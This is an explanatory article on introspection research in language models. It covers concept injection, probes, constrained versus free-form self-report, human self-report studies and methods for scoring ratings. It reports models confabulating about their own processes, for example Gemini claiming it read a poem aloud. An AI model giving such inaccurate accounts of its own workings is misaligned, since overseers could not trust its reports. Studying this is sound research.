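# Asking language models about their own internals: constrained prompts and free-form self-report

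## What it means to ask a language model about its own workings

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Researchers study such a model by testing what it does, recording the numbers it computes along the way, and asking it questions about itself. Anyone with a chatbot can try the last method at almost no cost. But models learn from text in which many people describe their own minds, so a model can sound introspective whether or not its words correspond to anything inside it. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty for the company's own Claude models.

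In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine short numbered sentences. While the model processed one of them, say the fourth, "Rain falls on the roof", they added a set of numbers to its internal state without changing the text. They then asked, "Which sentence was altered?" and scored only the digits 1 to 9 as answers. In this example, the right answer is 4. A random guess is right one time in nine, and marking the answer requires no interpretation.

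The other way is to ask an open question, such as "Describe what you notice". Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers added a pattern that represents text in capital letters, and the model reported an unexpected pattern that it linked to loudness or shouting. The advantage of an open question is that the investigator doesn't have to think of loudness beforehand, as they would when writing a fixed list of answers. But a reply of this kind makes several claims, and the experimenters had set only the added pattern. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, warns that beyond detecting and naming the concept, the rest of the response may still be confabulation, a plausible account that isn't based on the state it describes. Some replies are hard even to classify. After the concept "dust" was injected, the model wrote of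 "a tiny speck", which Anthropic classed as a hallucination, though a more lenient grader might have given it credit.

### The parts of a model that matter here

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it makes a forward pass, a single run of computation from the input to a prediction. The pass goes through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the numbers, called activations, that it receives from the layer before. OLMo 3 32B, the open model in the nine-sentence experiment, has 64 layers and passes 5,120 numbers per token from each layer to the next. At the end of the pass, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

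A constrained prompt can be answered from a single forward pass, while a free-form description needs a new pass for every token. Rubin and colleagues ran one pass, compared the logits of the nine digits and took the highest as the answer, without having the model generate any text. In a description, each new token joins the input for the next, so what looks like a further observation in the second sentence may be an inference from the first. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They asked models which of ten positions an experimenter had altered, with "none" as an eleventh answer, and scored only the logits at the first output position.

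Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a model's activations, then compare its output with the model's own answer. In the nine-sentence experiment, at an early stage of training, a probe picked the altered sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's answers were correct in 11.1%, which is chance. For the released version, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. Information can evidently be present in the activations long before it appears in the model's answers. The comparison favours the probe, which had 288 labelled examples to learn from, while the model had none in its prompt. An accurate probe also does not prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge the same care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of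 information in a network.

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it runs. In steering, they add a vector, which is a list of numbers with a direction and a length, to the activations. When the vector represents a concept, this is called concept injection.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Post-training covers the later stages, including fine-tuning, that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training may do much to shape how a chatbot talks about itself, but a model can answer a question about its activations without it, since the model that scored 89.6% had no post-training.

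### Between a fixed choice and a free description

A constrained prompt is a question whose possible answers the researcher fixes in advance. A free-form self-report is text in which a model describes its states, reasons or tendencies in its own words. Much research uses methods between these two extremes.

| Form | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Did you detect an injected thought at sentence 1? | One of two words |
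| Paired comparison | Which of these two sentences has the stronger injected thought? | One of two labels |
| Choice or location | Which of ten positions changed, or none? | One of eleven labels |
| Rating | How calm are you, from 0 to 9? | A number, and what the number means |
| One word | Name the injected concept. | Any word at all |
| Choice, then explanation | Which did you choose, and why? | The whole of the reason |
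| Free description | Describe what you notice. | Topic, vocabulary, length and number of claims |

The forms are ordered by how much they leave open, not by quality, and neighbouring forms can behave very differently. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the yes/no question, and at first it seemed to detect injections well. They then found that an injection also made the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. A general lean towards "yes" could not help the model when it had to pick one of ten sentences, but it still reached 88% accuracy in the best setting, compared with 10% for guessing.

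Ratings are less strict than yes-or-no answers because nobody has told the model what a 7 means. Asking for a rating can also disturb the state being measured. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models drew on information about their internal states when rating them, but that the rating question disturbed those states, so the ratings were a poor guide to what the states had been before the question. One-word answers can be hard to score. If the injected concept is capital letters and the model answers "shouting", someone has to decide whether that counts. A choice with an explanation contains two reports, and a correct choice is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

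### Asking people

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied whether the reasons people give for their choices are the real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and named the best. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and when the interviewers suggested that position had influenced the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

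In another of their experiments, the same people answered both an open and a direct question. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the rate of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked an open question about their reasons, the students almost never mentioned the pairs; they talked about the box, or about what their mothers used. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports did not match the pairs' estimated effect. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for one the number who did was 2.44 times the number the experimenters estimated had been affected.

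Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people do not observe the causes of their answers, but explain them by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with everybody else. If so, an outsider who never had the experience should explain the answers just as well. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, including her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The women then rated her and said how much each detail had swayed them. Observers who saw only a summary of each detail guessed how much it would sway a person. The two sets of answers correlated between .77 and .99 across four judgements. For the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated .98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the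 readers' accuracy was close to zero, and the observers did no better.

Nisbett and Wilson drew from this a stricter test of awareness, which requires a person's report to be more accurate than what an observer can infer from a general description. The test has outlasted the study, which is open to criticism. The study's correlations compare group averages over five details, and averaging can hide what an individual knew. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers did have some access to their own processes. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

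Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered that much depends on when people are asked and what they are asked about. In concurrent verbalisation, people say aloud what currently has their attention, while in retrospective verbalisation they answer afterwards from memory. On their view, reports go wrong when people are asked about something they never attended to, because they must then infer the answer instead of remembering it. "Why did you choose that pair?" is very likely such a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws a related distinction when comparing human explanations with those of models, which is that people may be able to report information that figured in their thinking without having access to the process that used it.

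Ericsson and Simon also give a reason not to assume that the constrained question is more rigorous. Suppose someone has solved a puzzle and the experimenter asks whether they used subgoals. A bare "yes" is weak evidence, because they could easily say it without remembering how they solved the puzzle. Naming particular subgoals right away is more informative, but only because the experimenter can check them against the puzzle and other evidence of how the person solved it. If the subgoals fit, the report is much stronger evidence.

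Survey research has compared the two formats directly. Schuman and Presser (2006), in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, released data from over 200 experiments in 34 surveys. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report one that asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Given a card with five options, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Among people who answered in their own words, only 21.3% gave an answer that fell under the matching code, and nearly 60% of all the open answers lay outside the five options. To check whether the card was badly written, Schuman and Presser rewrote it from the open answers, but the new options still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted. However, Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence that well-constructed closed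 questions sometimes classify respondents more validly than open ones.

### What carries over to models

The observer test applies to language models almost unchanged. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was asked whether its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. Its answers followed the style of the text it had just written, not the actual setting, and a different model given the same prompt and text could infer the temperature just as well. The model therefore had no privileged access, meaning information about its own state that an outsider with the same text could not get as reliably. Results on other tasks have differed, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

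The effects of question form seen in surveys of people also carry over to language models, at least in part. When Schuman and Presser asked whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, 59.6% agreed. When they gave a comparable sample the reverse statement, only 43.2% disagreed. Llama's lean towards "yes" is similar, although an injected vector caused it, not politeness or haste.

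A person explaining an earlier answer relies on memory, but a model answering a follow-up question processes the whole conversation, and its earlier activations can still affect the reply. Anthropic showed this by forcing the word "bread" into one of Claude's answers, where it made no sense, and then asking whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But when the researchers injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

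That experiment has no human counterpart. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, observes that an experimenter cannot set a specific representation in a person's head and then ask about it, and can only influence it through a stimulus. This is why Nisbett and Wilson could estimate how many students the word pairs had influenced, but not identify which ones. With a model, a researcher can run the same text with and without the injection and know what the true state of affairs was in every trial. This independent fact is the ground truth used to score the model's report. A researcher can also restart the model from the same point and ask the question in another form, and the model will have no memory of the first. Survey researchers need separate samples of people to do this.

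Models do not encounter concept injection in training, so success at reporting an artificial disturbance may not carry over to the states that arise in ordinary use. Anthropic also admits that it cannot be certain an injected vector represents in the model what the experimenters intend. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a request has no injected vector to check the answer against, and must find the ground truth some other way.

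## Deciding what is claimed and what would make it true

The right ground truth depends on the claim, and a free-form report often contains several. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model wrote six lines in rhyming couplets, then a six-step account of its process, from brainstorming to revision. According to this account, it had chosen a simple AABB rhyme scheme and read the poem aloud several times.

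The poem clearly rhymes in pairs, but it doesn't show whether the model settled on that scheme before writing the first line, which is a question about the model's computation. The model's claim that it read the poem aloud is false, because it had no means of doing so. Comșa and Shanahan allow that parts of the account might loosely match something real. For instance, the rhyme in the opening lines became part of the input for later lines and so helped to produce more rhyme. But they think the account as a whole is most likely an imitation of how human writers describe their work. Giving the account a single mark for accuracy would combine claims that need different kinds of evidence.

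### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Ground truth available | Format that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tendency | "I tend to take risks." | The model's choices in many separate conversations | A choice or rating; an open question to find tendencies nobody listed |
| Confidence in an answer | "I am 90% sure." | How often such answers are right, or the probability the model gave the answer | A number |
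| Factor that drove a decision | "Price mattered most." | What happens to the decision when the factor changes, or weights that researchers trained in | An open question first, then a rating for each listed factor |
| Content of a current activation | "I notice a thought about bread." | The vector that researchers injected, or a probe | Yes/no or a location for detection; one word for content |
| Algorithm used | "I added the units and carried the one." | A trace of the computation, checked by altering its parts | A free description, split into steps |
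| Emotion-like state | "I feel calm." | A probe or injected vector for the representation of calm; nothing agreed for a feeling | A rating or paired comparison |

A model's stated confidence can be checked against the probability it assigns to its answers or against how often those answers are right, and the two can differ. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right half the time and states that it is 90% sure, it has reported its own probability correctly but is badly calibrated. A researcher needs to decide beforehand which one the study will test. Even a correct statement about what the model knows may not come from examining that knowledge. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites a case in which the mechanism that registers whether a model knows of a person or thing appeared to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve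 facts about it.

For most decisions, nobody knows how much each factor counted, but researchers can train a model to have preferences that they know. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between options, such as two flats, according to five attributes. They drew the weight of each attribute at random and never showed the weights to the model. They then estimated the weights the model had learned from its new choices and compared them with the weights it reported. Random weights matter because a model that preferred cheap flats could have described its preference correctly by guessing what most people want.

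The open question comes first in this row of the table because a list of factors can suggest an answer. Nisbett and Wilson's students, for example, accepted influences they had not mentioned. When the question is about an algorithm, the list may also omit the true method. A free description avoids that problem, provided the researcher can turn each step into a prediction. For example, if a model really carries the one, disrupting that step should produce a particular kind of error. Lindsey notes that models can incorrectly describe how they do calculations.

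Reports of emotion are the hardest to verify. When Lindsey injected vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", some of the replies included claims of an emotional response, but he says the experiment was not designed to establish whether anything inside the model corresponded to them. A probe for calm could help test whether the model represents calm, but not whether it feels anything.

Researchers also disagree about which of these claims count as "introspection". Some use the word for a model's knowledge of how it would respond in a hypothetical situation. Lindsey would call that self-modelling and keep "introspection" for access to internal states. Two studies can therefore both report introspection even though they tested different rows of the table.

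### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey proposes four conditions that a model's description of an internal state must meet to show introspective awareness. He applies them to each response, so a model can meet them for one state and not for another.

The simplest test of a self-report is accuracy. If researchers inject the concept of bread into a model and it reports a thought about bread, the report passes. A report fails if the model claims to know a fact it doesn't, and Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud fails too.

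A grounded description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate but ungrounded, because the model learned that sentence in training and can produce it without inspecting anything. A report of an injected thought is grounded if the model makes it when researchers inject the concept but not on control trials, where they inject nothing.

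Even so, a manipulation can change both the state and the report without the report depending on the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Fine-tuning is an obvious place for it to arise. If researchers train a model on risky choices, the training may separately teach it to take risks and to call itself a risk-taker. The description would then be accurate, but the tendency to take risks wouldn't have caused it.

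In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to report the activation of a single neuron in its own network. On ordinary text, its reports correlated strongly with the true values. They then overwrote the neuron's value while the model ran. The reports still followed the new value for some neurons in early layers at tokens close to the question, with correlations as high as 0.86, but were no better than chance for neurons in late layers at tokens further back. The model had learned to predict the value from other signals that usually go with it. Including overwritten values in the training removed most of the problem.

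They accept a report as faithful only if it is accurate for both natural and overwritten values. Accuracy on natural values alone suggests bypassing, while accuracy only on overwritten values suggests that the model can detect an anomaly but can't read the state as it normally occurs. Concept injection tests only altered states, so even a very good result with injected concepts meets only half of this standard.

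Internality requires that a model's report not depend on reading its own earlier output. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. A model may infer that it has been jailbroken because its earlier replies look strange, but that report fails the internality requirement even if it is accurate. A report of an injected thought passes if the model makes it before writing anything that gives the concept away. For a constrained prompt, scoring only the first output token, as Zou and colleagues did, ensures this. For a free-form self-report, someone has to check whether the model mentioned the concept before or after claiming to notice it.

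The remaining criterion is metacognitive representation. The report must come from a second-order representation, which is an internal representation of another of the model's own representations. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the push. Lindsey counts this as a failure because the state produced the word directly, without the model first recognizing that state. He gives more credit to a "yes" when the model is asked whether it notices any unexpected thoughts, as long as it says "no" on control trials, because a push towards "love" does not by itself produce the word "yes".

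The narrow question is therefore a stricter test here than the open one, and Lindsey describes successes on "What are you thinking about?" as less impressive. But Llama leaned towards "yes" in general, so the yes/no question needs unrelated yes/no questions as a control. The evidence it gives is also indirect, and Lindsey states that he has not demonstrated a metacognitive representation.

### Privileged access and the temperature dispute

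Unlike these criteria, the definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) centres on a comparison between the model and a third party. Introspection, on this definition, is a process that gives information about an AI's internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says that they have a fever, they have reported a fact about their own body, but not by introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

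The definition only requires the model to be right more often than the outsider. It also limits how much computation the outsider can use. Without that limit, an outsider with full access to a model could measure any activation the model might report, and no model would ever have privileged access. Song and colleagues add that one might want to exclude very low-level states, since a shortcut to the value of one neuron hardly seems like introspection. That would exclude the neuron reports of Tang and colleagues, who present them only as a minimal prerequisite for understanding something more complex.

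Whether a model has privileged access also depends on who the outside observer is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* proposes a strict version in which the observer knows only the model's input and output texts and cannot reliably recover the quantity from them, while the model can access it because its internal states encode it. Similarly, we can only infer other people's hunger from how they look and what they say. In the case of the model with randomly weighted preferences about flats, someone who sees a single question to it cannot know the weights, but someone who can ask it to choose a few hundred times can estimate them, which is how Plunkett and colleagues obtained their ground truth. Singh and colleagues point out that the model has privileged access compared with the first observer but not the second. Anyone claiming privileged access for a model should therefore state what the observer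 was allowed to see and do.

The dispute over sampling temperature shows how much turns on the definition. To pick the next token, the system divides each logit by the temperature *T* before turning the logits into probabilities, so that the probability of token *i* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's logit. Say the leading token is 2 logits ahead of its nearest rival. At a temperature of 0.5 it is about 55 times as likely to be chosen, and at 1.5 only about 3.8 times. The higher setting therefore gives odder text. This step comes after the forward pass has produced the logits, so the pass itself contains no record of the setting. Temperature can affect what the model computes next only through the tokens already chosen.

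Comșa and Shanahan first asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, and it usually denied having one. They had more success when they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on what the sentence suggested about its temperature, and end with the word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered HIGH.

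They regard this as a minimal but valid case of introspection. By their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and the reasoning led to the answer. They chose temperature partly because people have no such setting, so the model could not just copy human descriptions of it, as it probably did with the poem. They did not measure how often the answers were right, and say they were offering an example, not an assessment.

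Song and colleagues measured it in the experiment that *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes, using two GPT models and two later Gemini models. They asked the models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a further study, each model judged its own sentences and those of the other models, all generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The models did no better on their own sentences than on those of other models.

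Those equal scores are weaker evidence than they look. Accuracy was no better than the random baseline in either case, so the scores can't show who would be better at the task. Including the factual and crazy sentences, whose style the instruction had largely fixed, probably also lowered the scores. The better argument is that temperature reaches the model only through the text, so anyone who has the text has the same evidence.

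Comșa and Shanahan wouldn't dispute that, since they describe the same causal chain. The disagreement is about which notion of introspection is useful. Song and colleagues want introspection to do something an external evaluator can't, and a model doesn't do that by reading its own output. Lindsey finds their definition more compelling. It is also the better choice for anyone who hopes to use self-reports in place of outside monitoring. Comșa and Shanahan's lighter definition is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a report has any causal connection to the state it describes.

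### Why privileged access may not be enough

Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires privileged access but argue that it requires something more. Their argument can be set out in five premises.

1. In the strong sense, introspection is a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. It uses second-order representations, with contents such as "my normal representation was manipulated".
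2. Every computation in a language model works on its hidden states, another name for its activations. A task can depend on those states without needing anything beyond an ordinary forward pass.
3. Sentiment analysis is a task like this. To label a review as negative, a model reads out something in its hidden states, and nobody thinks it has introspected on its representation of sentiment.
4. One state can vary with another without being about it. Imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a hidden state, meaning the length of its vector, goes above a threshold. If injections lengthen the vector, the rule will detect them reliably without monitoring the state as such.
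5. A genuine self-monitoring mechanism could print the same sentence on the same trials.

Accurate reports therefore cannot show whether a model has second-order representations, even when no outside observer could have made the same reports. Singh and colleagues compare the difference between using a state and representing it to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. All language models use their hidden states, but that doesn't establish whether they also represent them in this further sense.

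The threshold rule is a stronger example than sentiment analysis. It involves privileged access, because it responds to something that no reader of the text can see, yet it still seems too simple to count as self-monitoring. Sentiment analysis also shows that reading hidden states is not enough for self-monitoring, but it doesn't involve privileged access, since an outsider can tell that a review is negative by reading it.

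Someone can reject the argument's first premise. On inferential accounts of self-knowledge, people learn about their own minds by the same kind of reasoning they apply to other people. On a related view, they answer "Do I believe it is raining?" by considering whether it is raining. Neither view requires an inner mechanism that monitors mental states. Comșa and Shanahan place their definition close to the inferential accounts, and a model could satisfy it by reasoning from its own output. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such accounts are easier to satisfy and direct their argument only at the stronger notion.

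Singh and colleagues also don't accuse Lindsey of claiming the stronger notion, since he defines his target functionally, by what the model can do. They object that a term like "introspective awareness" encourages readers to assume more. But Lindsey's own list includes metacognitive representation, so both sides want a second-order representation. They disagree about how far a correct "yes" counts as evidence of one. Singh and colleagues have the better case on this point, because the threshold rule could also produce a "yes" at the right times.

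Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection. They count noticing an internal change as introspective access when the report meets the grounding and internality criteria and the change doesn't simply turn into the answer. To test that last condition, they studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In their ten-position task, one group of heads, the "gate heads", influenced whether the model reported any change, while one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model reported fewer positions, even though the later heads still carried the location. The location therefore doesn't pass straight into the answer. But a threshold rule with a gate attached would behave in much the same way, and these results don't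 show that any head represents a hidden state as a hidden state.

Experiments may not be able to settle this fully. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of an animal trained to call out when it sees red. It is hard to tell whether the animal responds to the red apple or to a representation of its own experience of red. If one representation can stand for both the apple and the experience, there may be no clear theoretical difference between the two cases. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation of another.

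### A ladder of claims

Researchers can still state how strong a claim their evidence supports. Each row below lists a stronger claim than the row above and the additional evidence it requires.

| Claim | Added evidence | A report that gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| The report predicts behaviour | Agreement with choices made in separate conversations | "I take risks", learned in the same training as the risk-taking |
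| The report is true of something internal | An independent measurement of the state or mechanism | "I am a transformer" |
| The report depends on that state | Reports that follow the state at both natural and altered values | A correct HIGH or LOW, inferred from the model's own sentence |
| The model has privileged access | Better accuracy than outsiders at equal or lower cost, with no clue in the text | "I am thinking about love", after a push towards the word |
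| The report is not a direct translation of the state | A question that needs a further step, and evidence of a separate mechanism for reporting | "My activations were altered", from a threshold rule with a gate |
| The report comes from self-monitoring | Evidence that a second-order representation produced it | |

Testing for privileged access requires an observer baseline and an input-only baseline. The observer baseline is how well another model or a person answers the same questions about the target model. The input-only baseline is how well a predictor does when it sees the input text but not the model's deeper activations. If either matches the model's score, the report didn't need internal access. On some tasks, a model that beats both might still be doing something simple. Asked whether its reply to a prompt would begin with a vowel, it might work out the reply internally and look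 at the first letter. Singh and colleagues observe that no outsider can do this from the prompt alone, but the model can do it without representing its own states.

How much a study must show depends on how people will use the result. If a company wants to know whether its model takes risks, a self-description that predicts the model's choices is useful regardless of what produced it. If the company also wants the self-description to stay correct after further training, it needs evidence that the self-description depends on the model's tendency to take risks and would change with it.

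Singh and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case for self-monitoring without proving it. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just to injected vectors. Later computation should use it as information about the model's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the representation from the cue that triggers it. For the threshold rule, that would require trials with a high norm and no intervention, and trials with an intervention and a typical norm.

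## Writing and scoring constrained questions

When a model correctly answers "yes" to a question about whether a thought was injected, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the model would have answered "yes" if no thought had been injected. Every constrained format has a similar problem, and the remedy depends on what the format measures and how the researcher reads the answer.

### What each format measures

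| Format | What it measures | Chance level | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the model reports a state | 50%, if half the trials contain the state | A lean towards one word, often "yes" |
| Forced choice | Which of two descriptions fits one case | 50% | A favoured label, or the option in a particular place |
| Choice among positions | Where the state is | 1 divided by the number of positions | Favoured positions |
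| Numeric rating | How strong the state is | A correlation of zero with the true strength | A few favoured numbers |
| Paired comparison | Which of two cases has more of the state | 50% | The case that comes first or last |

These chance levels describe random guessing, but a model can beat them by always giving the same answer. If 80% of the trials in a yes/no study contain an injection, a model that always answers "yes" scores 80%. With ten positions and a "none" option, a random guess is right one time in eleven, but a model that always answers "none" scores 50% if half the trials are controls. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for trials with and without the state being asked about.

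Asking a model to locate an altered sentence avoids the bias towards answering "yes", but it assumes that a sentence was altered. A paired comparison removes the need to decide what a rating of 7 means, and researchers use it for behavioural tendencies as well as internal states. But it gives only an order, so a model may correctly say that it was calmer in one conversation than in another without having been calm in either.

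### Reading the answer

The simplest way to get an answer is to sample one from the model, but the same prompt may then produce a rating of 4 on one run and 3 on the next. Taking the most probable label removes this randomness. Both methods discard the probabilities of the individual labels, which a researcher with access to the logits can keep.

Suppose a model rates its calm from 0 to 9 in two conversations. In the first, it gives ratings of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15. The average rating, weighted by probability, is

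3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.85

In the second conversation the probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and the average is 3.60. The most probable answer is 4 in both conversations, so anyone who recorded only that answer would see no change. Repeated sampling would need about 50 samples from each conversation for the gap of 0.25 between the averages to reach twice its standard error.

The average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which nobody has established. It also hides how spread out the probabilities are. A model that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 9 has the same average, 4.5, as one that splits it evenly between 4 and 5. The full distribution is therefore worth keeping.

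Some labels correspond to several tokens, such as a digit with and without a space before it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, combine the probabilities of all the single tokens that stand for a digit, then rescale the ten totals to add up to 1. Rescaling can mislead if the model was about to write something else. If a model puts 2% of its probability on digits and most of the rest on the opening words of a refusal, rescaling turns the refusal into a rating. The share of probability that fell on the permitted labels should appear alongside the result.

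A model may write a different answer even when a label has a high probability as the first token. Adding "My answer is" after the question can help prevent this by making the label the natural next word. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier evidence that written answers from instruction-tuned models are less sensitive to small changes in the prompt than first-token probabilities are. Researchers can also generate full answers for a sample of trials and check how often they match the highest-scoring label.

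Many commercial systems don't provide token probabilities. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) asked some of these models each question repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and used the frequency of each answer to estimate its probability. This method takes more queries and is less precise, but it requires no access to the model's internals.

### Correcting for a lean towards "yes"

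A model that says "yes" on 70% of trials with an injected thought may seem to detect most of them. If it also says "yes" on 65% of the control trials, it detects very little. Psychologists measure the difference with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The hit rate is the share of "yes" answers when the state is present, and the false-positive rate is the share when it is absent. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Here z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.65) is 0.385, so d′ is only about 0.14. Under the usual assumptions, a model with this d′ would be right about 54% of the time if it had to say which of two sentences contained the injection.

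A more cautious model might say "yes" on 20% of injected trials and 1% of controls, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. If half the trials contain an injection, a "yes" from this model is correct about 95% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model, so comparing only the hit rates would lead someone to pick the wrong model.

A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds half an answer to the count of "yes" answers and one trial to the total. This correction strongly affects the result when there are few control trials. With no false positives, the corrected false-positive rate is 4.5% for 10 control trials and 0.5% for 100, and this difference alone changes d′ by about 0.9. Studies that report zero false positives should also report the number of control trials.

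d′ removes a lean towards "yes" only if the lean is the same in both kinds of trial. It was not in the experiments of Hahami and colleagues, where the injection itself caused it. Suppose an injection raises the rate of "yes" from 20% to 60% when the question is about injected thoughts. That gives a respectable d′ of 1.1. But if the same injection also raises "yes" from 20% to 60% when the question is whether humans can breathe underwater, the d′ for that question is 1.1 as well, and the injection has simply made the model more agreeable. The unrelated control questions must therefore have "no" as the right answer, and the model must answer them under the same injection.

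### Checking ratings against a probe

Ratings can't be scored as hits or false positives, so researchers have to compare them with another measurement of the same state. Martorell and Bianchi derived this measurement from activations. They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, about 20 neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works. The model answered each question twice, once under instructions meant to make it happy and once under instructions meant to make it sad. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gave a direction from sad to happy, which served as a probe. They made three more probes this way, for bored and interested, distracted and focused, and impulsive and planning. A high score on the first probe therefore means that the model's activations resemble those it had when told to be happy.

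The model then held 40 conversations of ten turns each with another model that played the user. After each turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its current state from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was. They asked each question on a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its previous ratings. They took the probe score from the model's last reply, before it saw the rating question. The timing matters because *Don't Ask* found that the question can disturb the state.

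When the researchers took the most probable digit, the ratings were almost useless. On average, the model used between 1.1 and 3.9 different values, depending on the concept, and for impulsivity it gave the same number in every conversation for eight turns in a row. Sampling helped only moderately. The average weighted by probability varied much more. That alone proves little, since a number with decimals can take more values than a digit. But the weighted averages also followed the probe scores:

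| Concept | Correlation with the probe, 3B model | Change in rating per unit of steering, 3B model | Correlation with the probe, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.23 |

The correlations are Spearman's ρ, which measures how well two rankings agree. Random directions of the same length gave values between −0.11 and 0.17. A correlation over a whole conversation could arise because the rating and the probe score both drift over time, so the researchers also measured it at each turn separately. For every concept except focus, the correlation was already significant after the first turn.

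To test whether the ratings depended on the state, Martorell and Bianchi steered the model along each direction at strengths from −4 to +4. In the 3B model, all four ratings moved the expected way. Focus moved most, by about three points over the full range, even though it had the weakest correlation. A rating can therefore respond to steering without following the state very closely in an ordinary conversation, as the focus rating did.

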